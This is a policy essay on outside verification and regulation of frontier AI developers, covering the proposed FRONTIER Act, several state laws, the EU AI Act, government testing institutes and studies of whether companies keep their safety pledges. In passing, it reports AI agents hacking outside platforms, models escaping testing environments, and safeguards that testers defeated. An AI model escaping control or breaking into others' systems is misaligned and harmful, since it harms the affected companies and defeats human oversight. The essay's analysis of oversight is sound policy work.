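The bill oddly counts precautions as "adequate" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

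A model that should bring $500 billion of benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $15 trillion pandemic would pass comfortably, because the average loss is $150 billion. It would pass even if a $1 billion precaution would halve the risk, because the definition compares total benefits with total risk and doesn't take into account whether the company could cheaply reduce that risk. The verifier also has to estimate the benefits, which a team of virologists and security experts has no special ability to do. The developer will have its own estimate ready, which is unlikely to be low.

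The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the assessment.

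Six months is a long time when developers release new models within weeks of each other. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the IVO to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Officials can also order an extra assessment, for instance after an accident or a big change to a model.

IVOs get better access than compliance auditors do. The developer must give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and its security rules must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report, so if a company refuses to show it a set of training logs, the government will at least know that something was withheld.

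The IVO can't stop a launch. No developer needs a favourable report before releasing a model, and the bill itself doesn't oblige anyone to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A company could receive a damning assessment and release the model the next day. The government could intervene only if a catastrophe looked imminent (a later section covers these emergency orders and the fines). Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. This seems to be the most important thing to fix, since six-monthly assessments are most useful for problems that aren't emergencies yet.

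### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wants to be an IVO submits a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the organisation's tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, who will do the work, and how it will propose fixes and check that the developer makes them. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

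The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if:

- the plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change compromises the IVO's independence from the industry;
- progress in AI makes its methods obsolete;
- it fails in its legal duties;
- models that it verified turn out not to have acceptable precautions.

As an exception to the last rule, the IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing. It may also tempt them to list many minor doubts in every report, so that any problem that occurs later will already be listed.

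The bill does not require an IVO to be not-for-profit. METR could apply, and so could an accounting firm or a venture-backed start-up. The bill bans financial interests and result-based fees for compliance auditors, but for IVOs it leaves the details on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Those regulations will be hard to write because there are probably fewer than ten very large developers, each may choose its own IVO, and an IVO with two clients loses about half its income when one leaves. A later section examines whether inspectors in this position become lenient. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

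A donor-funded non-profit could avoid some of this by assessing developers for free. But a developer that expected a poor assessment from it could hire another verifier instead.

The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused it, so an IVO that was merely careless isn't liable. Freedman praises verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under the bill the main thing they stand to lose is their licence. The argument for compulsory insurance, by contrast, was that the inspector's own capital should be at risk. The case for the shield is that no firm would assess a frontier model if one mistake could make it liable for a pandemic. That's probably right about unlimited liability, but the bill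 could have made careless verifiers pay damages up to a cap, such as several years of fees.

All of this depends on an office that doesn't exist yet. King reports that the June draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing group, and given it a role in the IVO system. The July bill drops this and authorises no money for licensing. It charges developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a register. The government would have to judge each verifier's methods using staff the Commerce Department could spare from other work.

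### Which state laws it would displace

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, drew opposition over states' rights. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state rules for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. King explains that the draft originally covered state laws on AI model development in general, before the sponsors narrowed it.

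The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The ban covers less than the one in June, but it would be permanent instead of lasting three years.

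It's also unclear what counts as new. King takes the ban to cover only new state laws. But the text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and a court could decide that an existing law imposes a new obligation each time a company newly falls under it. The answer may matter a lot in Illinois, which already requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers.

AVERI likes the bill but wants state laws to stay until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. The bill's timetable supports this. The ban on state rules would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but Commerce would then have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed the first IVO on the day it finished them, developers would have another year to hire one, and the IVO might take six months to produce its first report. For about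 two years, states couldn't add protections and no IVO would have reported on any developer. Delaying the ban until the first reports arrive would burden developers very little.

King would override the states because fifty sets of rules could duplicate or even contradict one another, and a company can't easily train a different model for each state. This is a decent argument for a single standard, but adopting one doesn't require a gap in regulation.

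### Where the bill stands

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action by early September. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, announced on 1 December that a revised version of the July bill was under way. Evaluators would get "embedded access" to the largest developers, which would also have to report near misses. The government could order a developer to fix a specific problem, or pause a model, if the developer failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk. These changes would address two of the bill's biggest weaknesses. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but they would still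 need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed "parts of" the bill, including compulsory outside audits. OpenAI had never supported a federal requirement of this kind. It already faces audit rules in Illinois and may prefer a single national version, but its endorsement makes it harder for its rivals to call outside audits unworkable.

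The phrase "parts of" leaves room for objections, and developers have some fairly obvious ones. The most serious is probably secrecy, because an IVO would see unredacted records of how a company trains its models, and the bill doesn't stop the same IVO from working for a competitor. The paperwork also overlaps, since a very large developer would face a yearly audit, an assessment every six months and a summary of internal risks every three months. The bill would also give verifiers a great deal of protection in court but give none to a developer that passed everything. The burden on small companies is a weaker objection. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, stressed in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office (2026) that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

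Some campaigners think the bill is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a serious safety incident in confidence. But an engineer who knew that managers had misled the IVO could not use this channel unless an incident had occurred, and nothing in the bill protects that engineer from being fired. This matters a lot because the system relies on companies to show outsiders the right documents.

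### California, Connecticut and Virginia

California has moved faster than Congress. On 9 September 2026, the governor signed its verification bill, SB 813, along with AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors. Some essays on AI oversight incorrectly say that SB 813 failed.

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 with Fathom's support. The early version was close to Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have been voluntary. Certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage, but legislators removed that defence before the bill became law.

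They had good reason to, because the shield would have let a private body, chosen and probably paid by the developer, decide how easily injured people could sue. But the shield was also the main reward for volunteering. Trahan expects California to start certifying the evaluators who work with frontier developers soon. A certificate may help a customer or an insurer tell a serious evaluator from a bad one, but it does much less to make a reluctant developer hire an evaluator.

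In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report their misconduct. It would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. This cooling-off period is modest, but the voluntary White House accord has nothing like it.

These laws might survive the FRONTIER Act better than other state measures. The federal ban covers obligations on developers, and a rule about who may call themselves an auditor, or where an auditor may work the following year, places the obligation on someone other than the developer. A state rule requiring developers to use certified auditors would be much more vulnerable to the ban.

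Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification, and Virginia to study it. A pilot could answer questions that Congress is currently guessing at, such as how many organisations would apply for a licence, what they would charge, and whether any developer would hire one voluntarily. It can't show whether verifiers prevent catastrophes, because a few years without a catastrophe would look much the same whether the verifiers were good or bad.

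## The case for a government regulator

Every private arrangement described so far depends on government for a right of entry, a supervisor or a licence. If government does the hardest part of the work, it's natural to ask why a public body shouldn't do the rest.

### What only a government can do

A government can order a developer to hand over its records and punish it for refusing. It can also inspect a company without its consent and stop it from selling a product. Private bodies can do these things only if a government gives them the power or the company agrees. A regulator can be funded by taxes or a compulsory levy, so it doesn't lose income when it angers the companies it inspects. It also answers to voters, at least indirectly. People who think a regulator is too soft can elect someone who will replace its leaders, but they have no say in who runs a private body such as METR.

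Drug regulation is the usual precedent. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company hadn't tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. The next year Congress made manufacturers show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Under that law, a drug could go on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days. In 1960 a new FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company complained to her superiors. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had very few cases because thalidomide never went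 on sale there. An inspector who relied on the company for income would have found it much harder to keep refusing.

Aviation is a mixed example of government regulation. A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. It did this with Boeing's 737 MAX and failed to understand how dangerous one piece of the plane's flight-control software was. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Governments then grounded the plane worldwide, which no private inspector could have done. Aviation therefore supports giving a public body the power to stop a product, but a regulator with too few engineers of its own may still trust the company's judgment.

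### From disclosure to approval

"Government regulation" can mean anything from making a company publish a document to forbidding it to sell a model without permission.

| Duty | What happens | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety rules and reports accidents | California; New York from 2027 |
| Compulsory audit | An outside auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the rules | Illinois from 2028 |
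| Inspection on demand | Officials can demand documents and test the model themselves | European Union |
| Permanent inspection | Evaluators whom the state assigns work inside the developer | Proposed in California |
| Approval before release | The developer can't release the model until officials agree | Medicines; China, in part, for public chatbots |

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering chatbots to the public, though much of the testing concerns political content. No American or European law requires a frontier developer to get approval before launching a model.

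Approval before release also suits medicines better than AI. A drug can't hurt patients until they take it, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Dozens of recent incidents involved models that escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A regulator that only examined models just before launch could have missed these incidents. To catch them, it would have to monitor what developers do with models internally.

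### California's first attempt

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It was a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not require safety tests, yearly outside audits or the ability to shut a model down promptly, all of which SB 1047 would have required according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

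Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. Each company still writes its own framework, but breaking it is now illegal. These developers must also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers design their own precautions and disclose what they find, and government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step but finds that California still needs stronger outside evaluation, better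 information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. The law's effect also depends on how California implements it, including which companies it covers, how detailed it wants frameworks to be, and how it sorts through incident reports.

So far, California's SB 53 has relied more on trusting AI developers than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, leaving the state to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law creates no dedicated regulator and divides the work among existing bodies. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said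 it "does a little, not enough".

California's SB 53 did badly in an early test, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The public learned what happened largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it and let METR investigate. The law was designed to gather evidence about AI risk, but it did not require OpenAI to report an incident that provided some of the best evidence of the law's first year.

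### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Unlike California's law, it also creates a dedicated office to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

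Supporters wanted compulsory audits in both states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the requirement didn't survive in either law. It did survive in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the first American law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in January 2028.

The developer chooses and hires the auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor examines the company's published documents and its internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure it obeys the law. The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain every departure and recommend improvements.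 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's duties under the Act, while DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes a clause that limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, nobody would audit whether a developer had reported its accidents, which is where California's law failed.

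Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification. That seems right, but the shift is small. As with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the company writes the framework and can change it. The duty to have a framework begins in January 2028, so the first full audits may not appear until late that year.

### The European Union

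The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer of these models must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of those models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents.

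The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and most of its powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through the developer's API or with access to the source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer can't politely decline, as it can with METR. (What the Office can do about a dangerous model is a matter for a later section.)

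A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is rather generous, since a developer that dislikes outside evaluators has little reason to search hard for them. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

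Europe has gone further than any American state in giving officials a right to inspect AI developers. But the companies it most needs to inspect are mostly American, and a developer could respond to a demand it strongly objected to by keeping a model out of Europe. The model would still exist, and if it escaped from a laboratory in California, the AI Office couldn't do much about it.

### Governments that test models without regulating them

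Britain and the United States have public bodies that test frontier models but can't compel a developer to do anything.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and some of its senior people came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers give it early access to models by agreement. In late 2025 the Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat as another released six months earlier. These results are better evidence than a developer's own assurances, and they show that a government can hire people able to produce them.

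The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can choose to give the government access to models before release.

Voluntary access has let both bodies learn a great deal without waiting for legislation, but developers can refuse them, just as they can refuse METR. The government has more ways to put pressure on a developer that refuses, because it is a huge customer and can impose export controls. An American developer deciding whether to volunteer in June 2026 could see what had just happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. But such pressure leaves the company guessing what would satisfy the government, whereas a law would at least have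 to spell that out.

Some in the industry now want such a law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as writing that governments will need to "define the safe frontier" in law in 2027. A Microsoft paper recommends that the law limit the most dangerous abilities and that governments evaluate advanced models.

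Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Evaluators would need no licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording wasn't precise enough and promised to revise it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

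The advocates have a good case for licensing, because a company that can hire any evaluator can look for a lenient one. The court requirement is more defensible. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's own model four months earlier, and a judge would make it harder to do that for bad reasons. A judge would also make it harder to act for good reasons, because evidence that a model is dangerous often falls well short of proof that a disaster is imminent.

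### The ASSURE Act

California is now considering a much stronger law. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to strengthen SB 53, and in November they recommended that the state set minimum safety standards itself and require independent checks during training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield, who helped invent regulatory markets, was one of the four outside experts who advised on their report. Regulatory markets fit fairly well with state-set minimum standards, since Hadfield always wanted government to set the goals.

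The legislation followed on 7 December 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a bill, AB 1, that would place evaluators inside large frontier developers. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could neither pick a friendly one nor dismiss one who found something embarrassing, though evaluators could still befriend the engineers they work beside. Assignment by the state is the biggest difference from the audits in Illinois and from METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

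The bill would require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Critical incidents would include the kind of loss of control seen that summer. The bill would also strengthen protection for whistleblowers and let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

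*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the bill published the next day, notes that the bill lowers the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations and treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. The strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so they could cover a secretive venture with no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act might miss. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, assuming legislators fix some technical problems. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also praised it, though they spoke for themselves and their companies may disagree.

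A companion bill, SB 27, goes beyond checking whether models are safe. Newsweek reports that developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The state could then limit the share that goes to frontier research. Mowshowitz also supports this bill but would have thought it too risky a year earlier. One OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its limits on computing shares. The worry is reasonable because safety research also needs powerful models, and a company could relabel some ordinary research as safety work.

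### Can a government hire the right people?

A common objection to a government regulator is that its officials won't understand what they regulate. If good engineers cost $1 million a year, an agency won't hire many of them on ordinary federal pay, which stops at around $200,000. California is starting with very little expertise. The first two advisers from a new science programme joined its Office of Emergency Services and its Department of Technology in July 2026 (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*).

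People who understand the subject tend to have job offers outside government. After working on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53, one author joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI, though another author joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

A compulsory levy on developers could pay for high salaries, and Illinois already lets its agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. Persuading legislators to let officials earn several times what a governor does would probably be harder than raising the money. A regulator can also get by with fewer experts if it directs outsiders, as the ASSURE Act proposes and as Europe does when it pays METR for advice. But it needs enough staff of its own to notice when the outsiders are wrong, which the FAA lacked in overseeing Boeing.

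### Can it keep up?

The history of SB 53 is good evidence for people who think government is too slow. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing the stronger bill, and AB 1, which would fix its reporting rules, was introduced only in December 2026. Moses explains that California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them effective sooner. If AB 1 passes in 2027 without that vote, the fix will take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the hack, and AI developers will have released many models by then.

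Requiring approval before a model's release would raise a different speed problem. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and a frontier model might be obsolete after a wait that long.

The usual remedy is for legislators to set a broad goal and let an agency fill in the details. For example, the European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new Act, and inspectors already inside a developer can examine a new model the day it finishes training. An AI agency could also act first and hold hearings afterwards when a danger was urgent. These measures work, but they do so by giving officials more discretion, which makes people nervous about the next problem.

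### Who controls the regulator?

An agency that can stop a model can also stop it for bad reasons. A president might use the agency to favour a donor's company, punish one that criticised the government, or approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it.

American law long offered some protection against this. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to create commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service didn't fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and that September the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which put the 1935 precedent in question. Anyone designing an AI agency now has to plan for a president who can dismiss its leaders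 for refusing to approve or block a model.

CAISI has never had that kind of protection, and the lack of it has already had effects. In June 2025 the administration dropped "Safety" from CAISI's name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. In 2026 there was turnover among its directors, and the administration rejected a candidate for having worked at Anthropic. That decision is defensible as a way to avoid a conflict of interest, but it looks less innocent because the administration was quarrelling with the company over military uses of its models. Whatever the motive, CAISI lost its leader in the same summer that AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

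The export controls on Fable 5, which the Commerce Department later lifted, are harder to interpret. People who want a regulator can fairly point out that the government stopped a frontier model within weeks of its launch, and that nobody else has done this against a developer's wishes. But because there was no settled procedure, outsiders had trouble telling whether the controls were a safety measure or part of the dispute over military uses.

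A law could partly address this problem by requiring the agency to publish its standard in advance and give reasons when it acts against a company, which would have made the Fable 5 decision much easier to judge. Courts could review those reasons quickly. Supporters also see the ability to replace a regulator's leaders as part of its accountability to voters. An agency that no politician could influence would resemble the unelected non-profit boards they criticize. It is difficult to let elections change the rules without letting a president decide individual cases, and a published standard helps with that only if somebody independent can enforce it against the president.

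The other protection is to have more than one government involved. California's governor and attorney general don't work for the president, and neither does the European Commission. State politicians have their own motives, and Newsom's announcement of the November recommendations includes a paragraph attacking Trump. But California, the EU and the federal government are unlikely to all go easy on the same developer for the same reason. Moses notes that the Justice Department has a task force that targets California's AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding most of the duties in AB 1. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but it would also leave American oversight of them to whoever was president.

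## Whether developers keep promises that nobody can enforce

Every proposal for outside oversight assumes that a promise gives way when keeping it costs money and no outsider can insist on it.

A promise can also fail without anyone breaking it. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model becomes dangerous, then carries on when one does. Nobody can show that the developer broke its promise if it never defined "dangerous", and it did not break the promise if it had raised the threshold a week earlier so that the model no longer met it. Fines can deter breaches, but they do not fix vague promises, which need clearer wording, or stop developers from rewriting promises, which requires someone else to control the text.

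### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Seven companies originally made the eight commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined them by July 2024. The fullest check on whether the companies did what they said is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models and whether it pays people who report flaws, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

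The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and not say so, because describing its security helps attackers. Still, for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have said more.

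Some scores are also too generous. Eight of the companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, worth four of the 30 points, although they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

If the case for enforcement is right, companies will keep the cheap promises and neglect the expensive ones. The scores partly fit this prediction. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only Anthropic described a programme for catching employees who might steal its models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. But half the companies scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws. Inattention probably explains this better than greed,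 since such rewards cost a large company very little.

The study can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's businesses already fitted the commitments better. If so, even 53 per cent overstates the commitments' effect.

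### Promises too vague to break

Frontier safety frameworks ought to be easier to check, because each company writes its own and can be as exact as it likes. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 25 for a partial treatment with sparse detail, 50 for a decent one with important gaps, and so on up to 100. The phrase "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four subject areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Each company's total is a weighted average.

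The median total was 18 per cent. Anthropic got 34, OpenAI 33 and Cohere, in last place, 8. A company that copied the best treatment of each criterion from its rivals would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall is a choice. These are the scores of six companies on outside audit, on whether anyone inside has the job of challenging management's decisions, and overall:

| Company | Outside audit | Internal challenge | Whole framework |
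|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 50% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | 20% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promised yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would not cover whether the procedures worked. OpenAI promised outside tests of its security and safeguards but did not promise an audit of its compliance. OpenAI got half marks for internal challenge because it has a Safety Advisory Group, though its leaders can decide without the group. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

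Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind their study, helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score calls for some caution. They also scored documents rather than conduct, so a company that promised everything and did nothing would score well, while one with careful engineers but a carelessly written policy would score badly. They point out that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without an independent audit.

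The study does show that most frameworks rule out little. Companies typically say they will act when a model gives attackers "meaningful uplift", without saying how much help is meaningful. None sets a measurable limit on how often attackers may get past a model's safeguards. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It's hard to imagine evidence that would prove xAI had broken that promise.

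Developers can also reduce safety work in ways that no promise covers. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who favours an industry-funded regulator, says OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time on safety tests before release. This did not breach the White House or Seoul commitments, because neither set a minimum testing time.

A company may not know when it has crossed a safety threshold it set for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This can happen even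 if everyone is honest. Without an outside review, though, the public would have heard only the company's opinion and mistaken it for a measurement.

### Promises that developers broke

Clear breaches are rarer, partly because few promises are clear. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including the French developer Mistral, that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework but hadn't. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, after committing in its framework to share such results.

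Google got into a similar dispute in March 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card. Google argued that the release was experimental, and it published the card in April. Whether that was a breach depends on what counts as a release, which the promise's wording again leaves vague.

All of these cases involve a document that failed to appear, which outsiders can notice. Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received close to that share. Although the promise was unusually precise, the public learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked. The short list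 of known breaches is therefore poor evidence that breaches are rare.

However, developers do sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, at least when customers would notice the faults. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one piece of evidence for this.

### Promises that developers rewrote

Safety promises now fail most often because developers rewrite them, at least among the failures outsiders can see. The latest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The Institute gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the final grades are averages. Anthropic came first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek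 and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which covers the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, the highest grade the Institute recorded was a D+.

The grades are opinions, since each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether one harsh grader lowered a company's overall grade. One of the seven experts founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The ranking also depends on what people choose to measure. The Institute puts Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead.

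The Institute's main finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. This finding doesn't depend much on the grading, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

Anthropic's change drew the most attention. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the industry from its own plans and adds a safety roadmap, risk reports on its models, and a procedure for outside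 review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted to keep what worked and make its decisions more open. It was blunter in a remark that Mark quotes, saying it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had already written in the old policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival built equally dangerous models without them, so its promise to pause was never quite as firm as many people thought.

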